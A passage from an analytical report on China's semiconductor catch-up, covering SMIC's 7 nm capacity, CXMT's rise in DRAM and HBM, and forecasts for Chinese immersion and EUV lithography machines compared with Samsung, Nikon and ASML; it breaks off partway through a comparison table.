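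SMIC doesn't disclose its 7 nm output either, but it is clearly too small to meet demand. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than chip design ability. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) described SMIC as China's only foundry at this level. That may change because, according to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a rival foundry group.

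### Whose machines made the chips

A Chinese company makes these chips, and a Chinese company designs the best known of them, but China's chipmakers have relied on foreign machines. In 2006, foreign suppliers received about 97 percent of what those chipmakers spent on equipment. In 2008, GAO found that SMIC was testing Chinese-made tools but using none in commercial production. China had no domestic source of lithography machines at the time.

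Chinese tools have improved a lot since then, but SMIC's 7 nm processes came too early to rely much on them. N+1 was shipping before the October 2022 rules, and N+2 appeared in a phone less than a year after them, which is too little time to rebuild a production line around domestic machines. The role of domestic tools in N+3 is harder to determine. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, which seems to be a repost of another outlet's story, says that SMIC makes N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. That is weak evidence, but it fits the timing and the large stock of foreign machines in China.

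SMIC's 7 nm chips are good evidence of what skilled engineers can achieve with imported tools and no EUV. They would be evidence of indigenization only if SMIC made them on Chinese scanners, etchers and inspection machines, at a yield high enough for customers or the government to pay for them.

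## CXMT and China's entry into DRAM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in the eastern city of Hefei, is the closest Chinese counterpart to Samsung's memory business. It has won about 9 percent of the world DRAM market in ten years, while SMIC has about 5 percent of the foundry market after twenty-six years. Memory is easier to enter than the foundry market because buyers can switch suppliers without redesigning their products. CXMT also faces export controls on chipmaking tools, but DRAM makers have needed EUV less than logic makers have.

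### Technology from a bankrupt company

Zhu Yiming and Hefei's city government started CXMT in 2016. Zhu was an engineer who had worked in Silicon Valley before founding the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice. The city's investment companies put up 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion), according to the SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

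CXMT's core technology came from Qimonda, the German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A patent-licensing company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications for about €30 million in 2015 and licensed many of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

One of Qimonda's designs was particularly useful. A DRAM's wordline is the wire that switches on a row of memory cells, and Qimonda had learned to bury it in the silicon. The saving follows from

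cell area = n × F²,

where F is the size of the smallest feature and n depends on the layout. Burying the wordline cut n from 8 to 6, which made the cell a quarter smaller without finer lithography. Qimonda had long used trench capacitors, the design that Samsung rejected in 1987, but it was moving to stacked ones when it failed. Samsung, SK Hynix (formerly Hyundai's chip business) and Micron all now combine buried wordlines with stacked capacitors.

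A company can't learn to run a fab from licences and documents, as Samsung found in the 1980s. CXMT hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and led their early work on stacked capacitors. He could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep. Ping Er-xuan joined after a career at Micron, SanDisk and the toolmaker Applied Materials, and other engineers came from Qimonda's former research centre in Xi'an. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

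Unlike Taiwan's DRAM makers, CXMT had no licensor to go back to for each new generation, so it had to develop later ones itself, as Samsung did. This was probably good for it in the long run, but expensive. CXMT still had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion) after 2025, its first profitable year.

Hefei funded CXMT throughout and brought packaging companies and suppliers to the area around the fab. In December 2025, CXMT told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that control had passed from its founders to the city's state-asset agency, and that the company now has no controller. State investors still hold over 30 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the "no controller" structure is meant to reassure foreign officials who decide on export controls.

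CXMT's first product, in 2019, was an 8-gigabit (Gb) chip of DDR4, then the standard type of computer memory. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies it as the first 8Gb DRAM from China and puts its smallest features at 22 nm.

### Fujian Jinhua

Like CXMT, Fujian Jinhua was founded in 2016 with local government money to make DRAM. It hired Taiwan's UMC to develop the process. Micron accused engineers of taking its designs when they left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC. In October 2018, before Jinhua reached volume production, the United States put it on the Entity List, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its fab. UMC suspended the joint work. It pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

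By then CXMT had been selling DRAM for more than four years. The broad American controls of October 2022 came three years after its first product, when it had a working process and a fab full of foreign machines. Jinhua lost its suppliers before it had a proven process or revenue. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how well Jinhua's process would have worked, but it suggests that export controls do more damage before a chipmaker reaches volume production than after. Jinhua survived, and TweakTown reports a projection that in 2030 CXMT will have 950,000 of China's 1.41 million wafers a month of DRAM capacity, with Jinhua and two other companies sharing the rest.

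Anyone who counts CXMT as a Chinese success in memory should also count Jinhua as an attempt.

### Market share and the shortage of 2026

Counterpoint estimates each company's share of world DRAM revenue. The third-quarter figures below come from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, and the rest come from TechNode (2026), *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2*.

| Quarter | CXMT's share of DRAM revenue |
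|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9% |

*CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen 2026) cites an early Counterpoint estimate that CXMT had 7 percent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. That is almost certainly too low. CXMT's revenue that quarter was about $15 billion, so a 7 percent share would imply a world market of over $210 billion, but Counterpoint put the market at about $200 billion in the third quarter, after it had grown further.

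CXMT's share of revenue doubled within a year without a doubling in its share of output. AI data centres have caused a severe memory shortage, which has pushed up DRAM prices. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average price rose by 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters to March 2026. Together, these increases more than quadrupled the price. CXMT's shipments, measured in bits, rose only 11 percent in the last of those quarters.

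The effect on market share follows from

share of revenue = share of bits × (CXMT's average price ÷ the market's average price).

*A Chinese chip maker's shares surged 466% in their first day* (Chan 2026) cites Counterpoint estimates that CXMT shipped about 8 percent of the world's DRAM in 2025 and 9 percent in early 2026. CXMT had 4 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2025, so it was probably getting little more than half the average price per bit. By early 2026, it had 8 percent of revenue and was getting about nine-tenths of the average price. Most of its gain in revenue share therefore came from selling ordinary memory when it had become scarce.

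The larger companies helped to create this opening. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) explains that they moved capacity to servers and to high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, which left phone and PC makers looking for another supplier. Low-power memory, used mostly in phones, makes up about two-thirds of CXMT's business. The price of one common type rose around 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. In the third quarter CXMT's revenue grew another 19 percent, but the market grew faster, so its share slipped. Counterpoint thinks it could slip further as Samsung and SK Hynix ship more of their newest AI memory.

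### Profits and the stock market listing

In 2023, during a slump, CXMT's chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was still slightly negative in 2024. It reached 38 percent in 2025 and almost 90 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Li (2026), in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*, reports that the company expected to earn 131 to 132.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than three times its accumulated losses.

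CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and raised 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), about twice what it said it needed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO*, the prospectus assigns 13 billion yuan to DRAM technology upgrades, 9 billion to research and 7.5 billion to production lines. The rest is working capital.

The DRAM shortage brought CXMT more cash than its listing did. Its operations generated 131 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), more than twice the proceeds of the listing. An analyst quoted in Yicai's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* notes that a single fab typically costs hundreds of billions of yuan. The listing will matter more if DRAM prices collapse, because CXMT can then sell more shares instead of depending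 on Hefei.

### How far behind CXMT is

Estimates of CXMT's technical lag range from almost nothing to more than five years, depending on what is measured.

CXMT is nearly level with its rivals in phone memory, judged by product standard. It began mass-producing LPDDR6, the newest standard, for a Xiaomi phone in August 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). SK Hynix planned to start shipping its own version in the second half of the year. However, CXMT's half-year report described only samples and preparations for mass production, and the company has not disclosed yields or volumes. The standard specifies how a chip communicates with the rest of the device, so meeting it does not show how small or cheap the chip is.

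CXMT lags further behind in DDR5, the successor to DDR4. SemiWiki reports that TechInsights took apart a memory module containing CXMT's 16Gb DDR5 chips. TechInsights put the gap at three years because the three leading companies had started mass-producing such chips in 2021.

CXMT made the chip with its fourth-generation process, G4, which has 16 nm features and stores 0.239 Gb per square millimeter, 2.3 times as much as its first DDR4 chip. The dimensions match those of the 1z generation, which Samsung brought into production in 2019, so CXMT's process was more than five years behind when the chip appeared around the start of 2025. CXMT's largest DDR5 chips hold 24 Gb, while its rivals' hold 32 Gb, a gap the South China Morning Post describes as roughly one generation.

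CXMT's next process, G5, corresponds to the leaders' 1a generation, which Micron began shipping in January 2021. In February 2025, Li reported that CXMT planned to start mass production of 15 nm DRAM, presumably G5, in late 2026. If it kept to that schedule, it would still be more than five years behind in process. Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO* puts the gap lower, at three or four years, down from between six and nine. Morningstar doesn't explain how it measures the gap, but it probably takes products into account as well as process dates.

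Micron made its 1a chips without EUV, so CXMT can probably do the same. Morningstar expects progress to become much harder beyond the next generation, since the leaders now use EUV. It thinks CXMT can use repeated exposures and better packaging to keep the gap from growing, but not to close it.

### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT is weakest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind of memory that matters most for AI. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips wired together vertically so that they can pass data to a neighbouring AI processor very quickly. The recent generations are HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

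The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, unnamed sources told Reuters that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, though only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays this and adds that in tests the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in 2024, and both it and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4. CXMT is therefore more than two years behind SK Hynix if its chips are counted as HBM3E, and about four years behind if they are judged by performance.

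Stacking explains much of the difficulty:

yield of finished stacks = share of good chips × share of stacks that survive assembly.

For eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues estimated these shares at 35 and 70 percent, which gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. If each layer carries the same independent risk of failure, only about 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to around 20 percent.

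CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at 2026 prices it earns CXMT a higher margin. CXMT's listing prospectus contains no HBM project. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but they expect government pressure to raise this to 100,000 in 2028.

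Chinese AI chipmakers need HBM sooner. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies have since paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but hadn't named the manufacturer.

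### CXMT and Samsung at the same age

The table counts from Samsung's first DRAM sales in 1984 and CXMT's first DRAM in 2019. CXMT's bit share is Morningstar's estimate.

| Years since first DRAM | Samsung | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1986: 1.4% of memory sales, about a year behind with its 1M chip | 2021: 1% of DRAM bits |
| 3 | 1987: first profit in chips | 2022: no annual profit yet |
| 5 | 1989: parity in DRAM | 2024: selling slightly below production cost |
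| 6 | 1990: 16M sample slightly behind the leader's | 2025: first annual profit, 9% of DRAM bits |
| 7 | 1991: first to mass-produce 16M chips | 2026: 9–10% of DRAM revenue, about five years behind in process |

CXMT is well behind Samsung's pace in technology, but not in market share. Samsung took the DRAM lead with only about 13.5 percent of the market, because many companies shared the rest. CXMT's 9 percent would have made it a major producer then, but in 2026 it is fourth, behind Samsung (38 percent), SK Hynix (29 percent) and Micron (21 percent). Counterpoint thinks CXMT needs at least 15 percent to be competitive in the long term, and forecasts 11 percent by 2028. The brokerage Nomura expects 18 percent by the end of 2028.

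CXMT's entry into DRAM resembles Samsung's in several ways. Both companies chose a standard product, started with somebody else's designs, hired rivals' engineers and kept building through heavy losses. CXMT's capital spending averaged 188 percent of its revenue over two recent years, according to Morningstar, though Samsung's investment was larger relative to its chip sales in 1984 and 1985. Both companies recovered years of losses when prices suddenly rose.

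Samsung could buy any machine it wanted, but CXMT increasingly has to rely on Chinese toolmakers. In August it warned investors that new foreign restrictions could disrupt its production, Reuters reported. CXMT can partly make up for older technology by building more fabs. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. In 2025, CXMT had 11 to 13 percent of the world's DRAM capacity but shipped only 9 percent of the bits, so it needed more wafers than its rivals for the same output.

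CXMT's windfall also differs from Samsung's. The price floor of 1986 applied to Samsung's Japanese rivals but not to Samsung, whereas the shortage of 2026 has enriched every DRAM maker, and CXMT's three larger rivals collect 88 percent of the revenue. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT also spends over 30 percent more than these rivals to produce a bit of DDR5. If prices fell to 25 percent above the rivals' costs, they would still profit on each chip while CXMT would lose money.

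## Making lithography machines in Japan, the Netherlands and China

SMIC and CXMT both depend on lithography machines that foreign governments can stop them from buying. As late as 1989, South Korea also imported nearly all of its equipment and 90 percent of its raw materials, but nobody cut off its supply. Only Japan built a broad equipment industry while it was catching up in chips, and by 1980 it was buying about half of its chipmaking tools from domestic suppliers.

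Shin thinks Japan could do both because it already had a fairly well-developed machinery industry, which South Korea lacked. He also cites the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who found that German blast furnaces soon surpassed English ones in the 19th century, while latecomers "were slow to assimilate production of machine tools". A latecomer can order a large modern plant, but learning to build precise machines takes much longer. Samsung's and TSMC's catch-up times are therefore poor guides to how fast China can make its own lithography machines, and the companies that built such machines are better precedents.

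### Nikon and Canon

Canon brought out its first lithography machine in 1970, and Nikon its first commercial stepper in 1980. A stepper projects a shrunken image of the reticle onto one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats. Both companies made cameras, so they already knew how to design and grind lenses. The American company GCA had put a stepper on the market in 1978, so Nikon knew that such a machine would work and sell. The VLSI project, mostly a programme of chip research, also paid for some of the two companies' lithography work, and Japan's chipmakers were natural first customers. By the mid-1980s, about five years after its first commercial stepper, Nikon had overtaken GCA.

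Nikon's task was far smaller than China's is now. Its 1980 stepper printed features about one micron wide, using light from a mercury lamp, and the wafer stood still during each exposure. Alignment errors usually have to stay below about a third of the feature size, so that machine had to align layers to within roughly 300 nm. A modern scanner has to align them to within a few nanometers, about a hundred times more accurately, while the reticle and the wafer slide in opposite directions past a narrow slit of light. The reticle has to move four times as fast as the wafer because the lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size.

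ASML was also a latecomer. It came out of Philips in 1984 and passed Nikon in sales around 2002. That took about eighteen years, compared with five for Nikon. No government stopped ASML from buying parts or selling to the best chipmakers.

Japan then lost most of the market it had won. By 2024 ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines and Nikon had 1.3 percent. Nikon built an EUV research machine but never sold one for production, and Canon didn't get that far. Both failed to follow ASML into EUV despite having decades of experience, good lenses and advanced chipmakers at home.

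### From first light to commercial chips

News of progress in lithography can mean that a machine has produced light, printed a test pattern, gone to a customer for research or made chips for sale, and these stages can be many years apart. Most of the dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. The group forecasts AI development and studies lithography because it limits how many AI chips China can make.

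| Stage | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| First images in a laboratory | About 2003 | Mid-1980s |
| First research machine shipped | 2004 | 2006 |
| First machine shipped for production | 2006 | 2010 (early model), 2017 (volume model) |
| First commercial chips | About 2007, at 45 nm | 2019, at 7 nm |
| Later generation that China wants | 2018, at 7 nm | 2020, at 5 nm |

Samsung announced 7 nm production with EUV in October 2018, so the 2019 date could be a few months late.

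Immersion lithography took only about four years to go from first images to commercial chips because it improved a machine that already worked. ASML had sold DUV machines since 1991 and machines using 193 nm light, the wavelength immersion uses, since 1998. Adding water and adapting the lens was hard, but its engineers already had a reliable light source, stage and alignment system. No Chinese company has sold a 193 nm machine in any quantity, so China can't count on going from first images to commercial chips as quickly.

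EUV took more than thirty years to get from the first images to commercial chips, and thirteen years from the first research machine. In 2008, eleven years before those commercial chips, the American companies AMD and IBM used one of ASML's research machines to print a layer of a working test chip. A Chinese machine that produces EUV light, or even a working chip, could likewise be more than a decade from commercial use.

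### What an EUV machine has to do

Nearly everything, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to keep the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses.

A powerful laser hits tens of thousands of tiny falling tin droplets a second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. The German company Trumpf makes the lasers, and ASML bought its light source supplier, the American company Cymer, in 2013. ASML had first tried xenon instead of tin, a mistake that Chinese engineers can avoid.

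Mirrors then carry the light to the reticle and on to the wafer. Each consists of dozens of very thin layers and reflects only about 70 percent of the EUV that reaches it. The losses multiply:

light at the wafer = light from the source × (share reflected by each mirror)^(number of mirrors).

If each mirror reflects 70 percent of the light, about 2.8 percent is left after ten mirrors. If each reflected 65 percent, only about 1.3 percent would be left, and each exposure would take about twice as long. Any error in a mirror's shape also distorts the pattern. Germany's Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML on EUV. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the subsidiary.

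The stages that carry the wafer and the reticle have to accelerate hard and still keep their positions to about a nanometer. ASML's machines have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. In a vacuum the stages can't glide on a cushion of air, so magnets hold them up.

The reticle, or mask, is itself a mirror with a pattern on top. A defect buried in the mirror's layers can print a fault on every chip, and mask makers need special tools to find such defects.

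An EUV machine weighs about 180 tons and costs about $250 million, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years. It could afford this partly because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in the company. These customers also let ASML use their advanced fabs to find out what went wrong. A country that wants to copy the machine has to replace both the suppliers and these customers.

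### China's immersion machines

China started in 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded as part of a state research programme to build a 193 nm machine without immersion. That effort fell well short, and the government started another in 2008. SMEE then sold about $50 million worth of an older type of DUV machine, which used 248 nm light, before dropping it for lack of interest. Its 193 nm prototype of 2011, for 90 nm chips, has had negligible sales. The company did much better with machines for packaging finished chips, a far less demanding job.

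The fabs' reluctance was reasonable, because a chipmaker that could buy from ASML would have lost output and yield by choosing SMEE. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic machine in its fab. Export controls have since given Chinese chipmakers a reason to try domestic machines. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

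In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters source identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines.

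It isn't clear how far along these machines are. The Reuters source expected them to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. A day after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. In either case, as JP Morgan's analysts pointed out, the fabs still have to show that the machines can process thousands of wafers reliably.

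The planned output is also small. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 169 (ASML, 2026).

| Year | Aishengna's planned output | ASML's capacity | Aishengna's output relative to ASML's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 5 | About 130 | 4% |
| 2027 | About 20 | About 169 | 12% |

China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to make as many, and each would probably process fewer wafers than the imported ones. But China doesn't need to match ASML's world output, because 20 usable machines a year would help SMIC a good deal if it could get no others.

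The machines can print the features of 28 nm chips in a single exposure and could in principle make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Repeated exposures require much better alignment, so a machine that works well at 28 nm may give poor yields at 7 nm. ChinaTechNews adds that some critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries from suppliers have limited output in 2026.

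SMEE also showed several new machines in November and said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for making chips on wafers were domestic, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret because the remaining components may be the hardest to make. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Even a wholly Chinese machine could therefore stand idle without imported photoresist.

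China has made much more progress with other tools. Its chipmakers have bought many more domestic machines for etching, deposition and cleaning since the controls tightened. This makes lithography the clearest weak point, although not the only one.

### The EUV prototype and the light source

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The team finished it in early 2025, and it nearly fills a factory floor, according to the account in Daily Sabah (2025). The prototype was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. The engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to copy them. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates the wider effort,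 which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China has particularly struggled to copy Zeiss's optics, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Engineers can use salvaged parts to study a complete machine before China can make every part itself, but China can't equip an industry this way. Progress on the prototype may therefore be well ahead of progress towards a machine that a Chinese factory could build repeatedly.

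In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai. The company claimed that 90 percent of the source was domestic and said that mass production of the light source alone was three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*).

ASML's source produced 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). If speed depended only on power,

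wafers per hour = 125 × (source power ÷ 250 watts).

A 15-watt source would then allow about 7.5 wafers an hour. The true figure might be a little higher, because the time spent loading and measuring each wafer doesn't depend on power. Langdao lists its output as "above" 15 watts and doesn't say where in the system it measured this, so the comparison is rough. ASML has also developed a more powerful source, demonstrating 1,000 watts in April 2025.

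Langdao describes the model on its product page as a low-power source, but it isn't certain that this model was on display. Low-power sources have other uses, such as inspecting masks. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports a similar point from Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul. The South Korean company Esol makes EUV sources for inspection systems and could truthfully say that it had printed a pattern with one, but this would mean little for commercial chip production.

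### Applying ASML's times to China

The AI Futures Project forecasts two events: large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines, and of 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines. Its calculation has the form

forecast year = year China reached a stage + years the leaders took from that stage to the target.

It does this in two ways. The industry method compares when each side began developing the technology or sold its first machine of a given type. The product method identifies which old ASML machine resembles China's best current one.

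| Target | Method | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

For immersion, the group's industry method uses the 30 years from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine, to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. The group adds 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, and gets 2032. For the late date, it uses the 27 years from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 to the same TSMC chips. It adds these to 2011, the year of SMEE's first DUV machine, and gets 2038.

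Under the product method, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype is comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took eleven years to start 7 nm production.

Industrial development of EUV lithography began in 1997, when American chipmakers and national laboratories formed a consortium, and 5 nm production began 23 years later. China's effort might have started with the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 or in about 2021, when Huawei began supporting domestic toolmakers. The Shenzhen prototype corresponds to ASML's research machines of 2006 to 2008 under the product method.

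The group concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for EUV. The two methods agree quite well, but this isn't much reassurance, because both base their timelines on the same few companies and use almost the same end dates.

The immersion figures in the industry method are probably too long. In 1991 nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips. The industry went through many generations, each of which had to pay for itself, and toolmakers had no reason to build a 7 nm machine before chipmakers wanted one. China knows the target and can skip many of the products in between. But ASML inherited years of work from Philips, while SMEE started with much less, as the group acknowledges.

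The product method depends on which earlier machine a Chinese machine is matched to, and each year of error in that match moves the forecast by a year. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's research machines may overstate China's progress, because ASML had suppliers who could make the parts again. The EUV forecast also leaves out the failures of Nikon and Canon, so it estimates only how long China would take if it succeeded.

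The AI Futures Project gives reasons why the dates could be earlier or later but doesn't quantify them. China can read decades of published research, copy designs known to work, hire former ASML staff, steal trade secrets and take apart the immersion machines it already owns. The state's main chip fund has $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is one of its targets. Better AI could help with software and simulation. Chinese researchers are also trying to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, though this work is at an early stage.

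Other factors would slow China down. Its optics and materials companies have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when they began working on EUV, and one weak component can delay the whole machine. SMIC knows less about advanced processes than TSMC did, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a fault. Controls on other tools could also leave China without a good 5 nm line on which to test an EUV machine.

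Most of the advantages help engineers choose a design, but most of the obstacles arise when they try to make it reliable. The advantages should therefore save more years before the first working chip than after it.

The July reports came barely a month after this forecast and hardly contradict it, although ChinaTechNews presented them as an embarrassment. The group had already expected China to produce a machine comparable to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009 around 2027. If Aishengna's machines are that good and arrived in 2026, the product method gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. Successful 7 nm production on those machines within two or three years would contradict the forecast.

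### Why other forecasters give different dates

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm chips in large-scale production, 2032–2038 | 5 nm chips in large-scale production, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, 2026 | Machines in high-volume manufacturing, about 2028–2031 | No viable machine before about 2036 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
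| South Korean specialists, October 2026 | No date | Doubt a viable machine within a decade |
| Chinese government, reported in 2025 | No date | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |

The forecasts differ largely because they predict different events. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Those machines could be for 28 nm chips, and Aishengna might meet a loose definition of high volume by 2028. That would not fulfill the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is for 7 nm chips in quantity. UBS is probably still more optimistic about immersion, since its latest date is before the AI Futures Project's earliest.

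UBS and the AI Futures Project nearly agree on EUV, though they use different evidence. UBS studied patents for light sources and lasers and judged China to be where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML's machines entered mass production. Adding fifteen years to 2026 gives 2041, close to the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a secret project may not file them and a company can patent things it can't yet build. The patents UBS studied also cover only part of the machine.

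Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, which is a less bold prediction relative to UBS's than it sounds. As the AI Futures Project points out, ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, and the Shenzhen prototype arguably is already. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if commercial EUV production took until 2040. His prediction for immersion is stricter in one respect, since a fully domestic machine would have no Japanese parts, but he didn't specify a volume or chip generation.

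The South Korean specialists put more weight on China's record of announcements. Ahn told Jo that China had claimed to have a 193 nm machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. He suspects that publicity about prototypes is partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need results to show and can attract more money by publicising them. These are good reasons to discount an exhibition in Shanghai, but they apply less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which the team tried to keep secret.

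Chinese industry leaders don't sound much more confident. TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026) describes an article in which executives and academics, including a co-founder of SMIC, reported breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but said that combining them remained a challenge. They called the country's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak". They proposed, among other goals for 2030, a trial 7 nm line using only domestic equipment. Meeting that goal would put large-scale production in the early 2030s at best, near the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range for immersion lithography.

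The government's 2028 target for making the first working chips with EUV looks less extraordinary given that ASML's machines took eleven years to go from the first working test chip to commercial production. If China met its target and then took as long, commercial production would begin in 2039, or in 2041 if the first chips came in 2030. To start commercial production in the early 2030s, China would have to complete this last stage in less than half the time ASML took, with less experienced suppliers and less advanced fabs.

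## Which conditions differ for China

Japan, Samsung and TSMC could buy lithography machines and other things that China cannot. China also has some advantages they lacked. The last column of the table gives each condition's likely effect on China's catch-up time, with the strength of the evidence in brackets.

| Condition | Japan | Samsung in memory | TSMC | China | Effect on China's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
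| Foreign tools | Free to buy the best | Free to buy the best | Free to buy the best | No EUV, and licences for much else | Longer (strong) |
| Licences | American patents and processes | Designs from Micron, processes from Sharp | RCA's process, Philips's patents | IBM's 45 nm process, Qimonda's patents, little that is recent | Longer (strong) |
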